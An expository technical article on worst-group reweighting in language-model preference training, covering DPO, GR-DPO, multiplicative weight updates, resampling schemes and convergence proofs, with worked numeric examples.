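# Reweighting preference training toward the worst-scoring group: convergence, oscillation and overcorrection

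## Groups, preference data and the worst-group objective

Worst-group reweighting is a family of methods for training machine learning models on data divided into labelled groups. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all the data, so a model can do well on average while doing badly on a small or difficult group. Worst-group methods track each group's results during training and give more weight to whichever group is currently doing worst. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image and text classifiers. One task was to recognise waterbirds even against a land background, a combination that made up 56 of 4,795 training images. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, particularly in training on human preferences,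 where the groups may be people who want different things.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ given parameters $\theta$. Preference training starts from an existing model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a response $y_w$ that a person preferred and a response $y_l$ that the person rejected.

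Turning such choices into a training signal takes some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and lets the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

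Equal rewards mean an even chance. A difference of about 1.39 means that people pick the first response 80% of the time.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the pairs. It then trains the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that solves the penalised problem already determines the reward: it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

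$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}, \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over preference pairs, and the logarithms are natural. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of response $y$. The margin $m$ measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin is zero, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693 on every pair. The loss falls toward zero as the margin grows and rises without limit as the margin becomes more negative.

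### What can be a group, and what can be a score

A group is any labelled part of the training data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents the main preference-training method in this family, groups survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan by country, with 309 to 712 items for each. It also suggests grouping by topic or data source, for example separating pairs about helpfulness from pairs about harm. In *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the groups are reasoning tasks, including number puzzles and logic puzzles.

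Group membership can also change during training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into difficulty levels by the model's recent success rate, so a prompt changes group as the model improves. To keep noise from moving prompts back and forth between groups, the method moves a prompt only when its running average success rate crosses the boundary by a set margin.

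The score determines which group is worst. It may be a loss, an accuracy or a reward, and these can identify different worst groups on the same data. Consider two groups, with $\beta = 0.1$. On group A's pairs, the reference policy already gives the preferred response the higher probability. On group B's pairs, it gives the rejected response a probability $e^{20}$ times higher, which is plausible for responses hundreds of words long. If training brings the loss to 0.65 on each of A's pairs and 0.30 on each of B's, A is the worst group by loss. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the trained policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. By that score B is the worst group, with an accuracy of zero compared with 100% for A.

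This follows from a theorem by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The loss has to fall below a threshold set by the reference policy before the order flips, and for group B that threshold is 0.127. Chen and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, and fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs had flipped when validation loss was lowest. A method that shifts weight by loss and one that shifts it by accuracy could therefore push the same model in opposite directions.

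### From the worst group to a two-player game

Suppose there are $K$ groups, group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the data, and $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on that group. The average objective and the worst-group objective are

$$\min_\theta \sum_{g=1}^{K} s_g L_g(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

The maximum over groups is awkward to train on directly, because it jumps from one group to another. An equivalent form replaces it with group weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, which are non-negative and sum to one. (The set of all such weights is the simplex, $\Delta_K$.) For any policy,

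$$\max_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{w \in \Delta_K} \sum_{g=1}^{K} w_g L_g(\theta).$$

A weighted average of the group losses can never exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Maximising over the weights therefore gives the worst-group loss. With rewards in place of losses, training maximises the smallest group reward. The weighted form is still the standard one. For example, *TPO* (2026) formulates group DRO for preference data as a min-max problem over mixtures of groups.

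Written this way, training is a two-player zero-sum game. One player sets the policy's parameters to make the weighted loss small, the other sets the weights to make it large, and whatever one gains the other loses. An equilibrium is a pair $(\theta^*, w^*)$ at which neither player can gain by moving alone:

$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta^*) \;\le\; \sum_g w^*_g L_g(\theta^*) \;\le\; \sum_g w^*_g L_g(\theta) \qquad \text{for all } w \text{ and } \theta.$$

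The left-hand inequality implies that, at equilibrium, every group with positive weight has the same loss and no other group has a higher one. Otherwise, the weight player could gain by moving weight to a group with a higher loss.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the model. Ramesh and colleagues prove that one does when training adjusts only the last layer of the network and the reference policy is uniform, because the loss is then convex in the parameters. There is no such guarantee for full neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a non-convex loss. The lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but for any fixed weights, the policy that minimises the weighted loss has a worst-case loss of 1.0. No weights therefore make the 0.6 solution a best reply, as an equilibrium would require.

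### Two groups that want opposite things

The smallest interesting case has one prompt and two responses. The majority group supplies 80% of the data and always prefers the first response, while the minority group supplies the other 20% and always prefers the second. A single policy serves both groups and receives no information about which group a user belongs to.

Let $p$ be the policy's implied probability that the majority's answer is preferred, which is the value of $\sigma$ for that answer. The majority's loss is $-\log p$ and the minority's is $-\log(1-p)$. The average objective is $-0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons recovers the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. The worst-group objective instead minimizes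 the larger of the two losses, which gives $p = 0.5$, where the losses are equal.

| Objective | $p$ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| Worst-group | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

So the minority's loss drops by more than half, the majority's triples, and the average loss rises. If the majority has weight $w$ and the minority $1-w$, the policy minimizes the weighted loss at $p = w$. At $p = 0.5$ the two groups' losses are equal, so changing the weights doesn't change the weighted loss. But $p = 0.5$ is the policy's minimum only when the weights are equal, so the equilibrium is $p = 0.5$ with weights of one half each.

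In general, $p$ differs from how often the model gives the majority's answer. By another theorem of Chen and colleagues, when $p$ is the best fit to the pooled preferences, the trained policy's odds between the two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy is even between the two and $\beta = 1$, an 80/20 split gives matching odds of 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $4^{10}$, or more than a million to one in favor of the majority's answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that in the limiting case of no penalty, even a 51/49 split leads to a policy that always gives the majority's answer.

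At the worst-group solution, $p = 0.5$, the margin is zero, so the policy's odds on this pair equal the reference policy's for any $\beta$. If the reference policy favoured the majority's answer nine to one, the trained policy does too, and both groups' losses are still 0.693. Equal losses here mean that training has moved the policy toward neither group, not that the model gives each group's answer half the time.

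### When the prompt names the group

The discussion so far assumes that the policy cannot distinguish the groups. The same is true of the classifiers in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 work, where group labels are available during training but not at test time. In preference training, Ramesh and colleagues drop this assumption by adding the group's name or description to the prompt.

The conflict in the example then disappears. "Question, asked in Egypt" and "question, asked in Japan" are two different prompts, so one policy can answer them differently. Each group's loss can approach zero but never reach it, because fitting preferences held with certainty would require infinite odds. Ramesh and colleagues also prove more generally that, for a given reward function, an unrestricted policy has the same optimum whether training maximises the average penalised reward or the lowest group's penalised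 reward.

That result means that if the prompt names the group and the model has unlimited capacity, the weights don't affect whose preference the model learns. With named groups, they still matter in practice because real models share parameters between groups, see limited data and train for a limited number of steps, so some groups end up further from their optimum than others. If the prompt doesn't name the group, the weights determine whose preference the model favors when people disagree. The same loss curves therefore need to be interpreted differently depending on whether the prompt names the group. Naming the group also requires someone to supply the name whenever the model is in use.

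### Fixed weights, adaptive weights and GRPO

The simplest remedy for a neglected small group is to divide each pair's loss by the size of its group, so that every group counts equally. The trainer fixes these weights before training and they never respond to a score. In the opposed-groups example they happen to give the worst-group answer, $p = 0.5$, but only because the two groups mirror each other. Let the minority be a little divided, with 90% of its members preferring the second response and 10% the first. Equal weights now give $p = 0.55$, with losses of 0.598 for the majority and 0.778 for the minority. The worst-group solution is still $p = 0.5$ with both losses at 0.693, and getting there takes a weight of about 0.56 on the minority. (Disagreement inside a group also puts a floor under its loss, which causes trouble of a different kind.)

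Size is only one reason a group may do badly. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two groups of equal size but different response patterns. Weighting by size is then the same as ordinary training, but adaptive weights still lowered the worst group's loss. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also found unequal results across groups of equal size in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters, 20 for each of three conflicting tastes, and a single reward model agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served 40.3%. Weighting by the number of raters would have corrected almost nothing here, although they attribute the gap to majority dominance.

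The weights in the game are adaptive. The algorithm recomputes them during training from the groups' current scores, usually by multiplying each weight by an exponential of the group's loss.

The abbreviation GRPO refers to two different methods. Ramesh and colleagues use it for Group Robust Preference Optimization, but it also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The *DeepSeekMath* method samples several responses to one question and rates each against their average reward. The "group" is this set of responses, and the method has no groups of people or group weights. A later survey, *RLHF* (2025), calls the DPO version of Ramesh and colleagues' method GR-DPO to distinguish it from the *DeepSeekMath* method.

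*Multi-Task GRPO* uses both meanings of "group", since it weights tasks as groups and trains the policy with GRPO within each task. If the sampled responses to a question are all correct or all wrong, each response's reward equals the average and the GRPO objective can be zero. A task on which the model fails completely can therefore have the same objective value as one it has mastered, so Ramesh and colleagues use each task's actual reward to set the weights and keep the GRPO objective for updating the policy.

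### The feedback loop

With adaptive weights, training runs in a loop. The current weights scale how strongly each group's data affects the parameter update. The update changes every group's score, including the scores of groups that had little weight in that step, and the algorithm computes the next weights from the new scores. In the opposed-groups example, any weight above one half on the minority moves $p$ below 0.5 if the policy trains long enough to adjust fully. The majority then has the higher loss, and the weights start to move back. The data stays fixed throughout, but the objective changes in response to the policy's latest updates.

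## How the weights respond to the scores

The feedback loop needs a rule that turns the groups' current losses into new weights. Most methods in this family use multiplicative weights or a close variant. The multiplicative weights update is the solution to a small optimisation problem, and changing one part of that problem gives the main alternatives.

### Deriving multiplicative weights

Suppose training has reached step $t$ with weights $w^t$ and group losses $L_g^t$. If the weight player chooses new weights $w$, its gain is $\sum_g w_g L_g^t$. This gain is linear in the weights and, as before, is largest with everything on the worst group, however small its lead. A penalty on moving away from the previous weights prevents that jump. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate:

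$$\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, w^t) = \sum_g w_g \log \frac{w_g}{w_g^t}$$

The new weights solve

$$w^{t+1} = \arg\max_{w \in \Delta_K} \Big\{ \eta \sum_g w_g L_g^t - \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, w^t) \Big\},$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how much a higher loss counts against the cost of moving. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the weights sum to one, and setting the derivative with respect to each $w_g$ to zero, gives

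$$\eta L_g^t - \log \frac{w_g}{w_g^t} - 1 - \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_g = w_g^t \, e^{\eta L_g^t} \, e^{-1-\lambda}.$$

The last factor is the same for every group and only makes the weights sum to one. The result is the multiplicative weights update:

$$w_g^{t+1} = \frac{w_g^t \, e^{\eta L_g^t}}{\sum_j w_j^t \, e^{\eta L_j^t}}$$

The losses affect the new weights only through the differences between groups, because a constant added to every group's loss cancels in the fraction. The exponential keeps positive weights positive, so no group drops out entirely.

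### One step of GR-DPO

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues paired this update with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a network on small random samples. Their group DRO algorithm draws a group, raises its weight and then updates the model. It adds less than 5% to the running time, because training has to compute the losses anyway. GR-DPO keeps this structure, replaces the classification loss with the DPO loss and changes how the algorithm draws groups. With $N$ preference pairs in total and $N_g$ in group $g$, each step of the algorithm by Ramesh and colleagues runs as follows:

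1. Draw a group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, then draw a preference pair from it. This is the same as drawing one pair at random from the whole dataset.
2. Compute the pair's loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta \, \tfrac{N}{N_g} \, \ell)$. The other weights stay as they are.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move the parameters by $-\gamma \, \tfrac{N}{N_g} \, w_g \nabla_\theta \ell$, where $\gamma$ is the policy's learning rate and $w_g$ is the new weight from line 3. If the parameters leave their permitted range, project them back into it.

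The algorithm returns the last iterate, although its convergence theorem is about the average iterate.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for how often each group is drawn. In the opposed-groups example, the majority makes up 80% of the pairs and the minority 20%. If both weights start at 0.50, every pair has a loss of 0.693, and $\eta = 0.1$, one draw from the minority multiplies its weight by $e^{0.1 \times 5 \times 0.693} = 1.41$, which takes it to 0.59 after rescaling. One draw from the majority multiplies its weight by only 1.09. If the losses stay equal, four majority draws exactly cancel one minority draw, and draws occur in that ratio on average.

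Sagawa and colleagues' version draws every group equally often, so it needs no such factor. Ramesh and colleagues analyse both sampling schemes and choose the proportional one because it is more numerically stable. They also describe a version without sampling noise, for a linear model with a squared loss. It computes each group's loss on all of that group's data, updates every weight and then solves exactly for the policy that minimises the weighted loss.

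Line 4 uses the new weight, so a pair with a high loss increases its own influence within the same step. For the minority draw above, the gradient multiplier is $5 \times 0.59 = 2.93$, instead of the 2.5 that the old weight would give.

### What the weighted gradient does

Writing out the gradient of the DPO loss, the policy update in line 4 becomes

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \gamma \, \frac{N}{N_g} \, w_g^{t+1} \; \beta \, \sigma(-m) \, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big].$$

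(In the main text of their paper, Ramesh and colleagues omit the minus sign from the loss, which would reverse the weight update, and leave out the constant $\beta$ here. Their appendices include both.)

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends on how well the policy fits this pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 0 as the margin grows and approaches 1 when the margin is strongly negative. The group weight $w_g$ scales the update for every pair in the group, including pairs the policy already fits well.

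DPO therefore gives some extra emphasis to high-loss pairs even without group weights. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ equals $1 - e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss. In the earlier example of two groups with losses of 0.65 and 0.30 on every pair, it is 0.48 for the first group and 0.26 for the second. The factor depends only on the current loss and never exceeds 1. The group weight also depends on past losses, and the gap between two groups' weights can keep widening.

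### Weights as accumulated history

Dividing one group's update by another's removes the common denominator. Repeating this over all the steps up to $t$ gives

$$\log \frac{w_a^t}{w_b^t} = \log \frac{w_a^0}{w_b^0} + \eta \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \big( L_a^s - L_b^s \big).$$

The log-ratio of two weights is its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past loss differences. GR-DPO samples one pair at a time, so its sum contains noisy estimates of these differences.

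Engineers call this integral control, because the controller's setting depends on the running total of past errors. A heater under integral control keeps increasing its output while the room is too cold and starts reducing it only once the room is too warm. Here the loss gap is the error and the log-ratio is the setting. Even a tiny gap that persists eventually produces a large shift in weight. The weights can settle at nonzero values for several groups only when those groups have equal losses, which is also the equilibrium condition for the game.

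The disadvantage appears when the gap between two groups' losses changes sign. Suppose the groups start with equal weights, group A's loss exceeds group B's by 0.14 for 100 steps, and the gap then reverses. With $\eta = 0.1$, the log of the ratio of their weights changes by 0.014 per step.

| Step | Group with the higher loss | Log-ratio | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | A | 0.7 | 0.67 |
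| 100 | A, then B | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 150 | B | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 200 | B | 0 | 0.50 |
| 250 | B | −0.7 | 0.33 |

From step 100 to step 200, group B has the higher loss but group A has more weight. The delay grows with the length of the first phase. If A has the higher loss for 300 steps, its weight reaches 0.985, and B then needs 300 steps to catch up. After the first 100 of these, A's weight is still 0.94. A plot of the weights would show little movement, although the log-ratio is falling at a steady rate. (The constant gap keeps the arithmetic simple. In training, the policy responds to the weights, so the gap itself changes.)

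The step size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the losses. Ramesh and colleagues used 0.5 for GR-DPO on synthetic data and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the country survey. The survey runs used identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a target margin. With their settings, the IPO loss starts at 2,500 per pair, compared with 0.693 for DPO. Step size times starting loss is therefore 0.35 in the synthetic runs and 0.00125 in the survey runs, so the survey weights initially changed about 280 times more slowly per step. With the survey step size, a constant gap of 100 between two countries' losses would take about 28,000 steps to make one country's weight four times the other's.

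The weights no longer accumulate past losses if the penalty in the derivation measures distance from equal weights instead of from the previous weights. The solution is then $w_g \propto e^{\eta L_g}$, which depends only on the current losses. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* shows that this form corresponds to training on a smoothed version of the worst-group loss, which exceeds the true worst-group loss by at most $(\log K)/\eta$. In practice, the paper's method exponentiates a moving average of each group's loss, in which old losses fade, and then mixes in a small equal share for every group.

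For comparison, suppose each new loss makes up a tenth of the moving average, there is no equal share, and $\eta = 10$, so that a steady gap of 0.14 again gives a weight of 0.80. When the gap reverses, the weight falls below 0.50 within seven steps, however long the earlier phase lasted. But the weights now stay unequal only if a loss gap persists. In the earlier example of a slightly divided minority, the worst-group solution required a weight of about 0.56 on the minority with both losses equal. Equal losses would return these weights to 0.50, so the equilibrium leaves the minority's loss about 0.02 higher, whereas multiplicative weights can stay at 0.56 with no gap.

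### Changing the loss or changing the sample

An algorithm can apply a group weight of 0.3 in two ways. Reweighting draws examples on a fixed schedule and multiplies each group's gradient by its weight. Resampling draws from the group 30% of the time and counts every example equally. The expected gradient is $\sum_g w_g \nabla L_g$ either way, but the two methods differ in how much compute they use and in which losses are available to the algorithm.

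*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) implements both the reweighting and resampling versions for DPO training on several tasks. In the reweighting version, every task supplies an equal part of each batch. If one of four tasks has all the weight, three quarters of the batch uses computation without affecting the model. Resampling avoids this waste, but tasks with low weights then rarely appear, so the algorithm has little information about their current losses.

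EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's result is visible, divides each observed loss by the probability of drawing that option. If a group comes up in 5% of draws, its loss is multiplied by 20 each time, which gives the right total on average. The factor $N/N_g$ in GR-DPO is the same correction for fixed sampling probabilities. To keep the multiplier from growing without limit, Corrado and colleagues mix the learned weights $q$ with equal shares, sampling task $g$ with probability $(1-c)\,q_g + c/K$, where $K$ is the number of tasks. With four tasks and $c = 0.2$, each task has at least a 5% chance of being drawn.

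This correction assumes one draw per step, but Corrado and colleagues' published algorithm draws a whole batch, averages each task's loss within it and divides that average by $q_g$. With the same four tasks and $c = 0.2$, a task with $q_g = 0.05$ has a sampling share of 9% and appears in more than 99% of batches of 64. Its average loss therefore needs almost no correction, but dividing by $q_g$ multiplies it by 20. If every task appears in every batch, the weights stop changing when $L_g/q_g$ is equal across tasks. When losses are small and steady, the weights therefore settle in proportion to current losses instead of accumulating past ones.

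*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* reweights training by multiplying the learning signal from each prompt by the exponential of its difficulty level's score, up to a cap. Because the multiplier applies to each prompt, a level's total influence also depends on how many of its prompts are in the batch. A rare level can therefore have a high multiplier and still contribute little.

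With GRPO, a task's share of the prompts can also differ from its share of the gradient. This again happens because prompts whose sampled responses all earn the same reward have no reward-based gradient, and some tasks have more of these prompts than others. If two tasks each supply half the prompts, but 80% of one task's prompts and 20% of the other's have no gradient, the remaining prompts split 20 to 80 between the tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh and colleagues found such a mismatch on ARC, a set of pattern-completion puzzles, which was underrepresented in training batches relative to its weight.

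The remedy is to apply the weights to the prompts that remain after filtering. The sampler sets a target number of useful prompts for each task, then draws until it meets the target or reaches a fixed limit. To reduce the number of rounds, it oversamples each task by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, up to a cap, where $\rho$ is the task's recent share of prompts without a gradient. In the example, the factors are 5 and 1.25.

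### Switching to the worst group

As the step size in the multiplicative update grows, the rule approaches a hard switch that puts all the weight on the group with the largest accumulated loss. In the 100-step example, group A would have a weight of 1 until the accumulated losses are equal at step 200, and 0 immediately afterwards. The larger step size makes the change abrupt but doesn't shorten the delay. A hard switch based on current losses would move all the weight at step 100, but it would also move it whenever noise briefly changed which group was worst.

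Before group DRO was introduced, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used a rule close to a hard switch in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained language models on mixtures of restaurant reviews and news, with automatically identified topics as the groups. Their method ranks topics by average past loss and gives weight to the worst ones first, capping each topic's weight at its share of the data divided by a constant $\alpha$.

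Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and three topics have data shares of 20%, 70% and 10%, with average losses of 40, 30 and 60. The third topic has the highest loss, so it receives its maximum weight of $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. The first receives the remaining 0.5, and the second receives none, although it makes up most of the data. If the first topic's average loss then falls just below 30, its entire weight moves to the second topic in one step.

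Oren and colleagues report that training could become unstable when $\alpha$ was small. They kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or higher, kept each topic's weight to at least a tenth of its data share, and replaced the plain average of past losses with a moving average that favours recent ones. With these changes, the model reliably reached similar validation losses. Because they made the changes together, the result does not show how much the abrupt switching contributed to the instability. Sagawa and colleagues also observed instability with this algorithm in some settings. They replaced the selection of the worst groups with the gradual exponential update, which they considered important for stability and needed for their convergence guarantee.

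### Softmax weights updated by gradient

Another option is to write the weights as a softmax, $w_g = e^{\xi_g} / \sum_j e^{\xi_j}$, and update the unrestricted numbers $\xi_g$, called logits. In this form, multiplicative weights simply add $\eta L_g$ to each logit. *Multi-Task GRPO* instead updates the logits by the gradient of the weighted objective. Written for losses, the change in each logit is

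$$\eta \, w_g \big( L_g - \bar{L} \big), \qquad \bar{L} = \sum_j w_j L_j.$$

Subtracting $\bar{L}$ from every logit does not change the weights, so the only real difference from multiplicative weights is the extra factor $w_g$. If a group's weight is near zero, its logit barely changes, even when its loss is the highest.

The same expression appears wherever gradient ascent trains a softmax. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives it for a mixture of policies. It also notes that natural gradient ascent, which measures distance between distributions instead of between logits, gives the replicator equation, the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2022) describes the softmax gradient as a replicator-style update rescaled by the current probabilities.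 The two rules therefore differ in whether the penalty uses KL divergence between weights, which gives multiplicative weights, or squared distance between logits, which gives the softmax gradient update.

With two groups and a loss gap $d$, multiplicative weights change the log-ratio by $\eta d$ per step, and the softmax gradient changes it by $2 w_a w_b \, \eta d$. The softmax gradient is therefore half as fast when the weights are equal and about 50 times slower when they are 0.99 and 0.01. With a constant gap of 0.14 and $\eta = 0.1$, multiplicative weights raise a group's weight from 0.01 to 0.50 in about 330 steps. The softmax gradient takes about 3,900 steps, nearly half of them to get from 0.01 to 0.02.

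*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) compares the two rules in a game of matching pennies, in which the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Regret here is how much worse the learner does than if it had always played the better side. It stayed nearly constant under multiplicative weights however long the game lasted, but grew with the length of the game under the softmax gradient, even with the step size tuned separately for each length.

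The regret figures do not apply directly to training, because the opponent in this test follows a fixed script, whereas a policy in training reacts to the weights. Small weights will still recover slowly in training, because the slow recovery follows from the update rule itself. This matters in practice, because when Ramesh and colleagues trained on the strict worst-task objective with this rule, the weight on one of their three tasks fell close to zero.

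## What the convergence proofs guarantee

Group DRO, GR-DPO and AutoMixAlign all include proofs that training approaches the worst-group solution as the number of steps grows. The proofs rest on a classic result about repeated zero-sum games: if neither player could have done much better over the whole run with a single fixed choice, the players' average choices are close to an equilibrium. This argument requires a convex loss, and its conclusion applies to the average of all the parameter settings visited in training, which limits what it means for a language model.

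### The two-regret argument

The weighted loss is $\Phi(\theta, w) = \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$, and the lowest worst-group loss that any permitted policy can reach is $V = \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$. Training runs for $T$ steps and, for simplicity, computes every group's loss exactly. Group losses lie between 0 and $B$, the gradient of the weighted loss has length at most $G$, and any two permitted parameter settings are at most $D$ apart.

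Start with the weight player, whose best fixed choice in hindsight is to put all the weight on one group. Its regret is the shortfall from that choice:

$$R_w = \max_g \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_g(\theta^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi(\theta^t, w^t).$$

To bound it, follow the quantity

$$S_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_g \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_g(\theta^s)\Big).$$

Multiplicative weights that start equal are proportional to these exponentials, so $S_t / S_{t-1} = \sum_g w_g^t \, e^{\eta L_g(\theta^t)}$. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, the logarithm of this ratio is at most $\eta \Phi(\theta^t, w^t) + \eta^2 B^2 / 8$. Adding up the steps gives an upper limit on $\log S_T$. There is also a lower limit, because $S_T$ is at least $1/K$ times its largest term. Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$,

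$$R_w \le \frac{\log K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta B^2 T}{8}.$$

Reducing the step size increases the first term, because the weights take longer to shift toward the worst group, but it decreases the second, which is large when the weights change too much at each step. The sum is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \log K / T} \, / B$, which gives $R_w \le B\sqrt{T \log K / 2}$.

The policy player's regret compares its accumulated loss with that of the best fixed policy against the same weights:

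$$R_\theta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi(\theta^t, w^t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi(\theta, w^t).$$

Let $\nabla_t$ be the gradient at step $t$, and let $\theta$ be any fixed policy. A gradient step of size $\gamma$, followed by projection back into the permitted range if necessary, satisfies

$$\|\theta^{t+1} - \theta\|^2 \le \|\theta^t - \theta\|^2 - 2\gamma \, \nabla_t \cdot (\theta^t - \theta) + \gamma^2 G^2.$$

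If the loss is convex, $\nabla_t \cdot (\theta^t - \theta)$ is at least $\Phi(\theta^t, w^t) - \Phi(\theta, w^t)$, the policy's excess over $\theta$ at that step. Summing over all steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves $R_\theta \le D^2/(2\gamma) + \gamma G^2 T/2$. With $\gamma = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, the bound is $DG\sqrt{T}$.

The total $\sum_t \Phi(\theta^t, w^t)$ appears in both regrets with opposite signs, so it drops out when we add them:

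$$\max_g \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_g(\theta^t) = \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi(\theta, w^t) + \frac{R_w + R_\theta}{T} \le V + \frac{R_w + R_\theta}{T}.$$

The inequality holds because a weighted average of group losses never exceeds the largest of them. This bounds each group's loss averaged over the run. To get a single model, let $\bar\theta$ be the average of $\theta^1, \dots, \theta^T$. Convexity implies that $L_g(\bar\theta)$ is no higher than the average of the $L_g(\theta^t)$, and so

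$$\max_g L_g(\bar\theta) \le V + \frac{B\sqrt{\log K / 2} + DG}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps. The number of groups matters little here. Going from 5 to 50 raises the first term by 56%. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, use the same decomposition with randomly sampled pairs instead of exact losses. The expected error is then at most the sum of the two expected regrets divided by $T$. Sampling makes the regrets larger and makes the number of groups matter much more.

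### What GR-DPO's theorem assumes

Ramesh and colleagues prove the $1/\sqrt{T}$ convergence rate for GR-DPO in Proposition 3. They assume that each pair's loss is non-negative, convex, bounded and Lipschitz (its gradient has limited length), and that the parameters stay in a bounded convex set.

The DPO loss meets these conditions for a log-linear policy, though not for every model. A log-linear policy scores each response as $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, with fixed features $\phi$, and applies one softmax over all possible responses. The softmax's normalising term cancels from the margin, so the margin is linear in $\theta$ and the loss is convex. The limit on the parameters keeps the loss bounded. Ramesh and colleagues identify this case with last-layer training, for which they prove that an equilibrium exists. The uniform reference policy matters less, since another fixed reference only adds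 a constant to each margin.

The single softmax is a strong assumption because a language model applies a softmax at every token. Once two responses diverge, their later normalising terms no longer cancel, so the loss for multi-token responses can be non-convex even when only the last layer is trained. The country survey avoids this problem because each answer is a single letter. The lemma also no longer applies when training changes the whole network, because the features change too.

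The proof is also for a slightly different algorithm, which updates the policy and the group weights simultaneously, so the policy step uses the old weights. GR-DPO updates the weights first and uses the new ones in the policy step. If both step sizes shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$, this difference changes the constant in the convergence bound but not the rate.

That constant is large. With $N_{\min}$ for the size of the smallest group, $b$ for the largest possible loss on a pair and $a$ for the product of the parameter and gradient limits, the expected error is at most

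$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T} \cdot \frac{N}{N_{\min}} \big(a^2 + K b^2 \log K\big)}.$$

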